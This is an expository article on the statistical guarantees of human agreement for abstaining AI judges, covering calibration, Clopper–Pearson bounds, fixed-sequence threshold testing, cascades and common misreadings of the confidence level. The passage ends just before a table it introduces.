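# What human-agreement guarantees for abstaining AI judges do and do not promise

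## The abstaining judge and the guarantee attached to it

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models. Most often, it receives a question with two answers and names the better one. Developers use these verdicts to run benchmarks, rank models on leaderboards and supply the preference signal in training. AI judges are attractive because they can evaluate far more outputs than people could practically label. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts from the case of a million pairs of outputs.

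Some AI judges compute a confidence score for each item, give a verdict only when the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstain, usually passing the item to a stronger model or a person. A developer can use a modest number of human-labelled examples to choose a threshold so that, with a specified probability, the verdicts agree with human labels at a target rate. This guarantee of human agreement is mathematically sound under its assumptions, but it is easy to misread.

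### Verdicts and reference labels

An AI judge stands in for people, so it is natural to check whether people would have picked the same answer, and often they would not. According to *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges are known to favor an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because the judge's own model wrote it. Even small systematic errors of this kind can reorder a leaderboard or push a model in training toward wordy answers.

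Agreement among several AI judges cannot replace this check. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a group of AI judges rated answers to culturally specific questions. On the subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as the members of a human panel did. But their shared pattern of ratings was between 64 and 86 degrees away from the human one, where 90 degrees would mean no relation.

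The meaning of a target agreement rate depends on how often people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specification design, two human reviewers independently checked 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them, so a 90% target on that task is about the level of agreement between two people. A single AI verdict agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9%, on average.

A developer compares the judge's verdict with a reference label, which can come from different sources. For TL;DR, a set of summaries with several human annotations for each pair, Jung and colleagues use the majority choice. Their sample from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, has only one person's choice per pair, so they use that. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies a judge that decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct.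 There, the reference label comes from comparing the answer with an answer key, in one variant with the help of another language model. The mathematics of the guarantee is the same in all these cases, but the guarantee covers agreement with a different kind of label in each.

### Confidence scores and abstention

The simplest confidence score is the probability that the language model assigns to its own verdict. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Jung and colleagues propose a more elaborate score called Simulated Annotators. They show the model a few past choices by one human annotator, ask it to predict that annotator's choice on the new pair, and repeat this for up to five annotators. The score is the average predicted probability of the winning answer, so it is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

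Let c(x) be the confidence score of item x and λ the threshold. The judge gives a verdict if c(x) ≥ λ and abstains if c(x) < λ. An item that receives a verdict is an accepted item, and the share of all items that the judge accepts is the acceptance rate. Many papers call this share "coverage", which can be confusing because statisticians also use that word for how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one. A higher threshold lowers the acceptance rate and, if the score is informative, raises the rate of agreement on the accepted items.

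Setting the threshold at 0.9 without calibration does not ensure 90% agreement. Jung and colleagues tried this on TL;DR with GPT-4-turbo, a strong model at the time. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the accepted verdicts reached 90% agreement in only 42% of the splits, because the model's scores overstated its chance of agreeing with the annotators.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the confidence score only to rank items by how likely the model is to be right, so the score does not have to be a believable probability. If the ranking is poor, a calibrated threshold will be strict and the judge will abstain often, but the guarantee still holds. A judge with a useless score may accept nothing, so a stated agreement rate means little without the acceptance rate.

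### The calibration set and the population

Suppose a team wants to use an AI judge to compare two versions of a chatbot. The team draws 500 answer pairs and collects a human reference label for each. These labelled pairs are the calibration set, which the team will use to choose the threshold. It decides in advance to tolerate disagreement on at most 10% of accepted items, so the tolerance is α = 0.1 and the target agreement rate is 1 − α = 0.9. It also accepts a 10% chance that the draw of the 500 pairs will mislead it, so the failure probability is δ = 0.1.

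These settings are realistic. Jung and colleagues used the same calibration size, target and failure probability in their main test on TL;DR, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives 500 as an example of a moderate number of calibration points.

Suppose that 300 of the 500 pairs pass some fixed threshold and that the judge matches the reference label on 276 of them, an observed agreement rate of 92%. The team cares about the pairs it has not labelled, so it needs to know the true agreement rate, which is the probability that verdict and reference label match on an accepted item drawn from the whole population. This rate cannot be observed directly. A judge with a true agreement rate of exactly 90% would match on 276 or more of 300 pairs about one time in seven by luck. A valid procedure therefore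 has to leave a margin for chance rather than accept any threshold that looks good on the calibration set.

The required margin depends on how the team obtained its sample. The standard assumption is that every pair is drawn independently from the same population, so drawing one pair does not change the chances for the others. The number of disagreements among the accepted pairs then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Jung and colleagues base their guarantee on this fact.

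Some related methods need only exchangeability, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines as the distribution of the examples not depending on their order. Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. If the team had picked 100 questions at random, generated five answer pairs for each, and shuffled the resulting 500 pairs, their order would carry no information, so the pairs would be exchangeable among themselves. They would not be independent, because a judge that misreads a question will tend to fail on all five of its pairs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that exchangeability is enough for the basic guarantee of conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error rates to the outputs of any model. However, that guarantee is an average over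 calibration sets, which makes it a different kind of guarantee from the one the team wants.

Papers in this field often describe their guarantees as "distribution-free". Angelopoulos and Bates use the term for methods that assume nothing about the model or the shape of the data distribution, and that hold for finite samples, not only in the limit. The team therefore doesn't need to know how the judge works internally, whether its scores are reliable, or how hard the answer pairs are. The one remaining condition, stated explicitly in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), is that calibration data and future data must come from the same distribution, though the model's original training data may come from anywhere.

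### The guarantee

With these terms the guarantee fits on one line:

**P over calibration sets [ P(verdict = label | accepted) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ**

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true agreement rate on accepted items is at least 1 − α. For the team in the example, this means at least a 90% probability that its 500 pairs will yield a threshold at which the judge agrees with the reference label on at least 90% of accepted items in the population.

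The formula has one probability inside another, and different things vary in each.

The inner probability, P(verdict = label | accepted), concerns a future item. The item and its reference label are random, both drawn from the population. The judge, its prompt, the scoring method and the threshold λ are fixed, because the team has already run its calibration. The probability is conditional on acceptance, so it excludes the pairs that go to human reviewers. For any given threshold, it is a single number, the true agreement rate.

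The outer probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, meaning which 500 pairs the team happens to draw and which labels they carry. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different threshold, and with it a different true agreement rate. Everything else is fixed: the judge, the scoring method, the population, the size of the calibration set, the values of α and δ, and the rule that turns labelled pairs into a threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) states that the probability in its general version of the guarantee is over the sampling of the calibration data, and Badshah and colleagues say the same about their guarantee for an AI judge.

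The agreement target and the confidence level are both 90% in the running example, but the team sets them separately. If it kept α at 0.1 and lowered δ to 0.01, the target would still be 90% agreement, but the procedure could miss it on at most one calibration draw in a hundred. If it kept δ at 0.1 and lowered α to 0.05, the target would rise to 95% agreement, with the same one-in-ten chance of a misleading draw. Either change requires stronger evidence from the same 500 pairs, so the judge will usually abstain more often. Sometimes no threshold qualifies, and the judge must then abstain on everything.

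### Where the guarantee comes from

Abstaining classifiers long predate language models. Geifman and El-Yaniv trace the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Earlier research on abstention in neural networks had asked the user to set penalties for errors and abstentions, then looked for the balance with the lowest total penalty. Such penalties are hard to set in practice, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver, so Geifman and El-Yaniv let the user choose an error rate instead. Their algorithm takes a trained image classifier and a labelled sample, and returns a threshold at which the true error rate among accepted images exceeds the target with probability less than δ, taken over labelled samples. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9% while accepting almost 60% of the images. An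 error meant that the correct class was missing from the classifier's five best guesses.

The nested form of the statement comes from a separate line of work in statistics. In the 1940s statisticians developed tolerance regions, ranges computed from a sample to contain, for example, 90% of a population with probability 99% over the draw of the sample. Bates and colleagues generalized this to modern prediction models and to many kinds of error, and gave the (α, δ) form the definition that later papers use. Their method required the error to shrink steadily as the model's output became more cautious. But raising the threshold sometimes increases the error rate among accepted items, because the verdicts it removes contain proportionally fewer errors than those that remain.

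*Learn then Test* removed this restriction. Angelopoulos and colleagues use calibration data to test the hypothesis that each candidate threshold's true error rate is too high, and they keep only the thresholds for which they can reject it. One of their worked examples is an image classifier that abstains, which poses essentially the same problem as an abstaining AI judge.

In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Jung and colleagues applied the method to AI judges, with a language model choosing between two answers as the classifier and the human preference as the correct class. They also arranged judges in a cascade, in which a cheap model judges first and the pairs on which its confidence is too low go to a stronger one. On their Chatbot Arena sample, GPT-4 judging every pair agreed with the human label 77.8% of the time. The cascade met its target of 80% agreement while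 giving verdicts on 79.1% of the pairs, and most of those verdicts came from models cheaper than GPT-4.

Later work has widened the range of tasks. Badshah and colleagues let an unsure judge search the web and try again before it abstains. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two answers. The system first draws up a shortlist that contains the human favorite with high probability, then picks a single winner only when it can certify the choice as reliable.

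Suppose the team in the example has run its calibration, obtained a threshold, and written in its documentation that the judge "agrees with people at least 90% of the time, guaranteed with 90% confidence". A colleague looking at one accepted verdict may think this particular verdict has a 90% chance of agreeing with people. A manager deciding which chatbot to release may think the judge picked the better answer in 90% of the accepted verdicts. Another team, about to use the same judge on next year's models, may think the rate will hold on any new data.

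## Setting the threshold, step by step

The team used its 500 labelled pairs to set the threshold. The procedure from Jung and colleagues tests thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and compares α with an upper bound on the disagreement rate among accepted pairs. A simpler rule would take the loosest threshold at which the observed disagreement rate is below α, but this leaves no margin for chance. When Jung and colleagues tried the simpler rule on TL;DR with GPT-4-turbo and a 90% target, the accepted verdicts met the target in only 47.5% of random splits.

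### The procedure

The team first chooses α, δ and a list of thresholds that runs from strict to loose. For a similar problem, *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the list 0.99, 0.98, and so on down to 0.01. The team then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the judge on every calibration pair, and record its confidence score and whether its verdict matches the reference label.
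2. At the strictest threshold on the list, count the accepted pairs (n) and the disagreements among them (k).
3. From n and k, compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate among accepted pairs.
4. If the bound is at most α, the threshold passes. Move to the next looser threshold and count again.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed. If the strictest threshold fails, the judge abstains on everything.

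The upper bound is one that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. It is the highest true disagreement rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still be reasonably likely, where "reasonably likely" means a probability of at least δ:

**U(n, k) = the largest R for which P[ Bin(n, R) ≤ k ] ≥ δ**

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n independent pairs, each with probability R of being a disagreement. Badshah and colleagues give an equivalent formula in which U is the 1 − δ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Any spreadsheet can compute this quantile.

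The team can also check a threshold without computing U, because U is at most α exactly when P[ Bin(n, α) ≤ k ] ≤ δ. They calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer disagreements if the true rate were exactly 10% (α). If that probability is 10% (δ) or less, the threshold passes.

### The running example

The earlier example, with 24 disagreements among 300 accepted pairs, would fail this test. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, the probability of 24 or fewer disagreements would be about 14%, which is more than δ.

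Suppose that the team's actual calibration set gives the counts below. The list has only a few thresholds to keep the example short.

| Threshold | Accepted pairs (n) | Disagreements (k) | Observed rate | Probability of k or fewer if the true rate is 10% | Upper bound U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.8% | 6.6% | pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 1.7% | 8.2% | pass |
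| 0.85 | 300 | 22 | 7.3% | 7.0% | 9.7% | pass |
| 0.80 | 330 | 28 | 8.5% | 20.7% | 10.8% | fail |

The team stops at 0.80 and uses 0.85, which accepts 60% of the calibration pairs. The 0.85 threshold passes narrowly. With 23 disagreements among its 300 pairs, the probability in the fifth column would have been 10.2% and the threshold would have failed. The 0.80 threshold fails even though its observed disagreement rate is below 10%, because it adds 30 pairs and six disagreements, and 330 pairs can pass with at most 25 disagreements.

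The team must now ignore every threshold below 0.80, because the procedure doesn't allow it to skip over a failure. This holds even if the next threshold would pass when tested alone, for example with 30 disagreements among 400 accepted pairs. The team can pick any threshold that passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee covers all of the passing thresholds at once, so the team could use 0.90 if it wanted a wider margin and could accept more abstentions.

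An exact bound matters at these sample sizes. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, is looser because it works for any error measured between 0 and 1. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives its formula as exp(−2n(α − k/n)²) for observed rates below α. For 22 disagreements among 300 pairs, the formula gives 65%, while the exact value is 7%. With Hoeffding's inequality, a team could tolerate only 11 disagreements, half as many as with the exact calculation.

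### Where the sequence has to start

Jung and colleagues suggest starting from a very strict threshold such as 0.999. On 500 pairs, such a threshold may accept only a handful, and a handful can never pass. With no disagreements at all, the probability in the shortcut is (1 − α)ⁿ, so a threshold can pass only if

**n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)**

For α = δ = 0.1 this gives 21.9, so at least 22 accepted pairs are necessary. Twenty-one are too few because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would get through 21 pairs without a disagreement about 11% of the time, which exceeds δ. A target of 95% agreement would require at least 45 pairs. If the list starts at a threshold that accepts fewer pairs than the required minimum, the first test fails whatever the labels are, and the judge abstains on everything.

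The team therefore has to start lower. In their example of an abstaining image classifier, Angelopoulos and colleagues drop every threshold that accepts fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. This makes the list of thresholds depend on the calibration data, but the proof below assumes that it does not. A cleaner solution is to run the judge on other pairs from the same population, which need no human labels, and start at a threshold that accepts, say, a fifth of them.

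Starting with barely enough pairs is also risky. Suppose the judge's true disagreement rate at the first threshold is only 3%, well within the tolerance. If the threshold accepts 22 calibration pairs, a single disagreement ends the procedure, and the chance of having none is about 51%. Nearly half of all calibration sets would then produce a judge that never gives a verdict. If the threshold accepts 100 pairs, it can pass with up to five disagreements, which happens about 92% of the time for the same judge.

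### Why the procedure is valid

The proof has two steps, one about a single threshold and one about the sequence.

Suppose a single threshold, which the team fixed before looking at the calibration data, is bad, meaning that its true disagreement rate R is above α. Among the n calibration pairs it accepts, the number of disagreements follows Bin(n, R). The threshold passes only if this number is small enough, for example 22 or fewer when n is 300. If R were exactly 10%, that would happen with probability 7.0%. Since R is higher, the probability is lower still. The team chose the cut-off for each n so that a bad threshold passes with probability at most δ.

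This doesn't yet cover the threshold the team ends up using, because the team chose it after seeing the data. Jung and colleagues' proof shows that U is above the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ for a fixed threshold λ, then substitutes the selected threshold for λ without accounting for this difference. But a bound that holds 90% of the time at each threshold can fail more often at a threshold selected because its bound was low. With 100 thresholds, up to ten of the bounds could be too low on an average calibration draw, and a rule that selects for low bounds will tend to pick one of those. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the proof with the same step.

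The theorem is nevertheless true, because the procedure tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues supply the missing argument, which applies to any sequence of tests of this kind:

Some thresholds on the list may be bad. The team doesn't know which ones, but that depends only on the judge and the population, not on the calibration draw. Let λ* be the first bad threshold in the order of testing. If the procedure ends with a bad threshold, that threshold is either λ* or a later one, so λ* must have passed, since otherwise the procedure would have stopped there. But λ* is a single threshold that doesn't depend on the data, so by the first step it passes with probability at most δ. The procedure therefore ends with a bad threshold with probability at most δ.

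If the list contains no bad thresholds, the procedure cannot choose one. If no threshold passes, the judge gives no verdicts, so there is no agreement rate to guarantee.

This argument explains why the team may not skip a failure. If it continued past λ*, other bad thresholds could also pass, and δ would no longer limit the total probability of accepting one. The argument also explains why the team can test many thresholds without making each test stricter. The usual remedy for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. For a list of 100 thresholds, each test would have to meet a failure probability of 0.001, and 300 accepted pairs could then contain at most 14 disagreements, compared with 22 under the fixed order.

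### Whether disagreement has to rise as confidence falls

Jung and colleagues observe that, for their judges, disagreement nearly always rises as the threshold loosens, and write that this "allows us to use fixed sequence testing". Later papers have read this pattern as a condition of the guarantee. According to Jin and colleagues, the guarantee assumes that items with higher confidence have a lower risk of disagreement, which is a structural weakness of the method because the assumption can fail in practice. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* makes the same claim for choices among more than two answers, where the pattern fails more often.

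There is good evidence that the pattern breaks down. With ten candidate answers, *Localize-Then-Decide* compares agreement rates at 20 thresholds and finds 18% to 35% of the pairs of thresholds in the wrong order, depending on the judge and the dataset. But the proof above doesn't rely on the pattern. It uses only the first bad threshold in the order of testing, which exists whether the disagreement rate rises steadily, zigzags or falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that any order gives valid error control as long as nobody used the calibration data to choose it.

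A judge gives fewer verdicts when its confidence is misleading. Suppose a judge is most confident about pairs in which one answer is very long, and is often wrong about them. Its true disagreement rate is 15% on the 100 calibration pairs with the highest scores and 5% on the next 300. A threshold that accepts all 400 would have a disagreement rate of 7.5%, which meets the target. But the procedure first has to pass the stricter threshold that accepts only the top 100, and with a true rate of 15% it does so in only about one in 600 calibration draws. In almost all the other draws, the judge abstains on everything.

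A team that expects this problem can start the sequence at several points on the list, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove valid. Each starting point gets an equal share of δ. With five starting points, a failure at the strict end no longer stops the whole procedure, but 300 accepted pairs can contain at most 19 disagreements instead of 22.

Jin and colleagues also ran experiments with 500 calibration items, a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.1, repeating the calibration on 1,000 random splits of four datasets. The table shows how often the accepted test items met the target when the judges were a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B.

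| Confidence score | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 86.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 74.9% |
| Simulated Annotators | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| Score learned by Jin and colleagues | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |

A second cascade did worse. Its success rates were between 37% and 74% for Simulated Annotators and again 0% for the model's own probability on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

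These numbers are far too low for a valid procedure, and a poor ordering of the items cannot explain them. In the two runs with a result of 0%, the judges accepted 58.6% and 72.3% of the items, so the calibration items must have shown disagreement rates clearly below 15%, or the thresholds would not have passed. Yet the test items missed the target in all 1,000 splits. When the items are split at random, the test half cannot be worse every time. Measuring success on a finite test set adds noise that can pull a valid procedure somewhat below 90%, but not to zero.

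Something else must have gone wrong, such as a difference between the calibration and test data or an error in the implementation. One possible source of error is the instruction in Jung and colleagues' paper to stop at "the last time" the bound is below the target. A programmer could take this to mean the loosest passing threshold anywhere on the list, although the formula that follows requires all stricter thresholds to pass too. Under that reading, a zigzag in the disagreement rate would weaken the guarantee, but it would not explain a success rate of zero. The learned score's results also suggest another cause. It ordered the items better than the other scores on every dataset, yet its success rate on HH-RLHF was only 51.6%, when the theorem guarantees 90% for any score.

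The success rates in *Localize-Then-Decide* have a different problem. With ten candidate answers, a target of 81% and δ = 0.1, the standard procedure succeeded in 48% to 79% of splits with a single judge and in 64% to 68% with a cascade. The highest rate, 79.3%, was for GPT-OSS-120B on HH-RLHF. For the same runs, the paper reports an average agreement of 86% on accepted items, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points across splits. These figures are inconsistent. With that average and standard deviation, agreement would fall below 81% in fewer than one split in ten, whatever the shape of the distribution, but a 79.3% success rate means that it did so in about one in five. The paper's success rates are therefore weak evidence against the standard procedure.

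Unlike the standard procedure, the paper's proposed alternative depends on an assumption of this kind. To combine the error rates of the shortlist and the final choice, the proof assumes that the shortlist becomes less likely to miss the human favorite as the confidence threshold rises. The paper supports this assumption with experiments.

A better ordering still helps, because it lets the judge accept more items. In the cascade shown in the table, the learned score raised the acceptance rate from 34.1% with Simulated Annotators to 38.4% on AlpacaEval, and from 31.0% to 36.9% on HH-RLHF.

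### Cascades of judges

Each judge in a cascade has its own threshold, and any of these thresholds could be bad. Jung and colleagues therefore divide δ equally among the judges. They calibrate the first judge on the whole calibration set, remove the pairs it accepts, calibrate the second judge on what is left, and so on.

The cascade's true disagreement rate is a weighted average of each judge's true rate on the items it accepts. If every judge's rate is at most α, the cascade's is too, so the cascade can miss its target only if at least one judge does. With three judges, each has a failure probability of at most δ/3, so the probability that the cascade misses its target is at most δ.

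The division makes each test harder to pass. For δ = 0.1 and three judges, each test is allowed a failure probability of about 3.3%. A judge with no disagreements then needs at least 33 accepted pairs to pass, compared with 22 if it were the only judge. With 300 accepted pairs, it can have at most 20 disagreements, so the threshold of 0.85 in the running example would no longer pass. Later judges also have fewer pairs to work with, and these are the ones earlier judges found difficult.

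This argument also has a gap. The test for the second judge is valid if its calibration pairs are a random sample of the items that the first judge passes on. They would be if the first judge's threshold had been fixed in advance, but the team chose it using the labels of the same pairs. In the running example, the first judge's threshold stopped at 0.85 because the next 30 pairs contained six disagreements. Those 30 pairs now go to the second judge, and the first judge would probably have done better on 30 new pairs from the same range of confidence scores.

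How much this matters depends on the second judge. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, the leftover pairs make it look worse than it is, and the only harm is a stricter threshold. If it is strong where the first judge is weak, the leftover pairs make it look better than it is, and its threshold may be too loose. The effect is not visible in the experiments of Jung and colleagues, whose cascades met the target in 90.2% to 91.0% of splits on three datasets. But those experiments can't rule it out for other combinations of judges, which a guarantee is also supposed to cover.

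The team can close the gap by calibrating each judge on labelled pairs that it did not use to set the earlier thresholds. It might use 250 of its pairs for the first judge and the other 250 for the second. The first judge's threshold then does not depend on the second half, so the pairs in that half on which the first judge abstains are a random sample of the items that the second judge will see in use. The proof for a single judge therefore applies without changes.

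Using a fresh half of the pairs for the second judge reduces its sample. Suppose the first judge in a two-judge cascade accepts 60% of the pairs and the second accepts half of the remainder. If both judges use all 500 pairs, the second accepts 100, which can contain up to four disagreements at a failure probability of 5%. With a fresh half, it accepts 50, which can contain only one disagreement.

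The team can avoid both the division of δ and the fresh split by treating the whole cascade as one judge. Before looking at the calibration labels, it lists combinations of thresholds, one threshold per judge, ordered from strict to loose. For each combination, it counts all accepted pairs and disagreements, regardless of which judge gave the verdict. It tests the combinations in order and stops at the first failure. The earlier proof still holds with combinations in place of single thresholds, and every test can use the full δ. A good order is hard to find because there are many ways to loosen three thresholds together. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning the order from a separate part of the data.

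### Searching on one calibration set

Searching among several thresholds without a fixed order can undo the guarantee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* is an example. Its system needs two thresholds, one for the judge's first verdict and one for its verdict after a web search. Badshah and colleagues prove that the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any fixed pair of thresholds, but their algorithm checks every possible pair, keeps those whose bound is at most α, and selects the one that accepts the most items.

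The proof doesn't cover this selection. The algorithm takes its candidate thresholds from the uncertainty scores in the calibration set, which has 1,000 items in the main experiments, so there can be up to a million pairs. Each bad pair has a small chance of passing, and the algorithm will select one that passes if it accepts more items than the other passing pairs. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that certifying the selected pair "requires accounting for this search", and they test a version with a Bonferroni correction that divides δ by the number of pairs.

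The corrected version is valid, but it can make the tests very hard to pass. With δ = 0.05 and a million pairs, each test's failure probability must be at most one in 20 million. At a tolerance of 10%, even a judge that makes no mistakes would need 160 accepted items to pass. The table shows how the correction changed the acceptance rate on four sets of factual questions, with Qwen3-8B as both the judge and the model under evaluation.

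| Tolerance (α) | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63% → 1% | 2% → 0% | 87% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| 0.15 | 91% → 64% | 24% → 0% | 100% → 93% | 49% → 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% → 93% | 82% → 5% | 100% → 100% | 74% → 30% |
| 0.25 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 72% |

Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected version for their main results. They argue that the Bonferroni correction is much too pessimistic here, because neighboring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same items and so tend to pass or fail together. This is true, and a better correction could probably achieve a much higher acceptance rate than Bonferroni does. They also point out that the uncorrected version's error rate stayed at or below α in all their experiments. But that error rate is an average over 100 splits, so it doesn't show how often individual calibrations missed the target.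 The uncorrected version may work well in practice, but it does not have the guarantee that the paper's abstract describes. Testing the threshold pairs in a fixed order would provide that guarantee without any correction.

The same problem arises when a team tries out different prompts, judges or confidence scores. Suppose the team writes 20 prompts, calibrates the judge with each on the same 500 pairs, and keeps the one that accepts the most items. For simplicity, suppose also that each prompt has one threshold, which accepts 300 pairs and has a true disagreement rate just above 10%, so none of the prompts meets the target. Each still has about a 7% chance of passing, and if their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one passes would be 77%. Prompts for the same model share many of their mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but it is hard to know by how much, and the team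 can no longer say that it is at most 10%.

Unless the team reports this, the final documentation will describe only one prompt, one threshold and a calculation that is correct in isolation. Anyone relying on the guarantee should therefore ask how many configurations the team calibrated before choosing this one.

The team can do this properly in two simple ways. First, it can divide δ by the number of prompts. With 20 prompts, each test then has to meet a failure probability of 0.5%, and 300 accepted pairs can contain at most 16 disagreements, compared with 22 for a single prompt. The team can then choose any prompt that passed. Alternatively, it can set aside some labelled pairs for development, perhaps 100 of the 500, and compare the prompts on those. It then calibrates only the winner, using the remaining 400 pairs and the full δ. The second approach is usually better when there are many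 candidates, because the development pairs can be used for any number of comparisons.

Retrying after a failed test also counts as searching. The team might lower the target from 90% to 88%, or label another 100 pairs and repeat the test on all 600. Either retry gives a bad threshold another chance to pass. A team that expects to need a second attempt can reserve part of δ for it before the first.

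## What the probability in the guarantee refers to

The team in the running example now has a threshold of 0.85 and a guarantee of 90% agreement with 90% confidence. The confidence level, 1 − δ, describes how often the calibration procedure would produce a threshold that meets the agreement target if the team repeatedly drew new sets of 500 pairs. It is not the probability that the 0.85 threshold from this draw meets the target.

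### Repeating the draw

Suppose 1,000 teams use the same judge, list of thresholds and population. Each draws its own 500 pairs, collects its own labels and runs the procedure once. The teams don't know the true agreement rates, which are 91% at the threshold of 0.85, 89.5% at 0.80, and higher than 91% at the stricter thresholds. A team then misses the 90% target only if the threshold of 0.80 passes on its pairs. This requires 25 or fewer disagreements among about 330 accepted pairs, when 35 would be typical, and it happens in less than 5% of draws. Fewer than 50 of the 1,000 teams would end up with a threshold that misses the target. This is below the 100 that the guarantee allows, because δ is only an upper limit on the failure probability.

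Each team's threshold has a definite true agreement rate. A team that ended at 0.85 has met the target and a team that ended at 0.80 has missed it, though neither team knows which is true of its own threshold. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, explains that a guarantee of this form "bounds the probability of a non-representative calibration set". Once a team has drawn its 500 pairs, whether they are representative enough is no longer a matter of chance.

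If the calibration draw was misleading, the judge's true rate of agreement with humans stays below the target every day until the team recalibrates. A δ of 10% therefore doesn't mean that the judge will miss its target on one day in ten.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how far the true agreement rate can fall below the target, although large shortfalls are much rarer than small ones. With 300 accepted pairs, a threshold whose true agreement rate is just under 90% passes in about 7% of draws. At a true rate of 88% it passes in about 0.6% of draws, and at 85% in fewer than one in 10,000.

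### The chance that this judge meets the target

The guarantee cannot be shortened to "there is a 90% chance that this judge meets the target", because that sentence gives a Bayesian probability for the true rate of one particular threshold after the data are in. To calculate it, the team needs a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each possible true rate was before calibration. Neither the labelled pairs nor δ provides one.

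The prior can make a large difference. Suppose many teams each calibrate a different judge, each with a single threshold that accepts 300 pairs. The good judges disagree with people on 5% of accepted pairs, and the poor ones on just over 10%, which narrowly misses the target. A judge passes with 22 or fewer disagreements, which happens in 97% of draws for a good judge and 7% for a poor one.

| Share of good judges before calibration | Share of good judges among those that pass |
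|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 12% |

The guarantee holds in every row, since a poor judge passes less than 10% of the time. But in the last row, 88% of the judges that passed don't meet the target. If there were no good judges, every judge that passed would be poor, and the guarantee would still hold. In the other 93% of calibrations, the judge abstains on everything, which counts as a success under the theorem.

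The 10% limit applies across all calibrations, including those that produced no usable threshold. Readers who see only the certificates that teams decided to publish therefore cannot assume that the limit holds for those certificates alone.

The team could do the Bayesian calculation for its own judge. If it considers every disagreement rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible beforehand, then 22 disagreements among 300 pairs give a probability of about 93% that the true rate meets the target, so the tempting sentence is roughly right in this case. But this prior treats a disagreement rate of 60% as just as plausible as one of 5%, which nobody familiar with AI judges would believe. A prior based on how similar judges performed on similar tasks would be better, and it could raise or lower the probability.

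People often make the same mistake with confidence intervals, to which the upper bound U is closely related. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed with a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues surveyed psychology students and researchers for *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014). They described a fictitious professor who reports a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and asked whether each of six statements about it was true. All six were false. One was that the true mean had a 95% chance of being between 0.1 and 0.4. Of the 442 first-year students, who had not yet taken a course on statistical inference, 58% marked it true, as did 59% of the 118 researchers. Only three of the researchers rejected all six statements.

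The survey is better evidence of confusion than of a firm belief in the Bayesian reading. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would accept three statements on average, and the researchers accepted 3.45. Miller and Ulrich raise another objection, that respondents may have understood the statements in an unusual but correct sense, and Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) respond to it in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. The percentages may be different for people who build AI judges, but Hoekstra and colleagues found that researchers who rated their own statistical knowledge highly did no better than the others. A team therefore can't assume that technically trained readers will understand "90% confidence" correctly.

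### Repeated calibrations in experiments

Researchers can imitate the imagined repetitions by randomly splitting one labelled dataset many times. Each time, they calibrate on one part and check the agreement rate on the rest. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* states that the share of successful splits should be at least 1 − δ.

Jung and colleagues ran 1,000 random splits per dataset with δ = 0.1. They used 500 calibration pairs for TL;DR and Chatbot Arena, and 392 for Auto-J, a smaller AI-judge benchmark that also allows ties. Their cascade consisted of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, 2023 and 2024 models that are far weaker than today's. The table compares this cascade with GPT-4-turbo alone under the simpler rule based on the observed disagreement rate.

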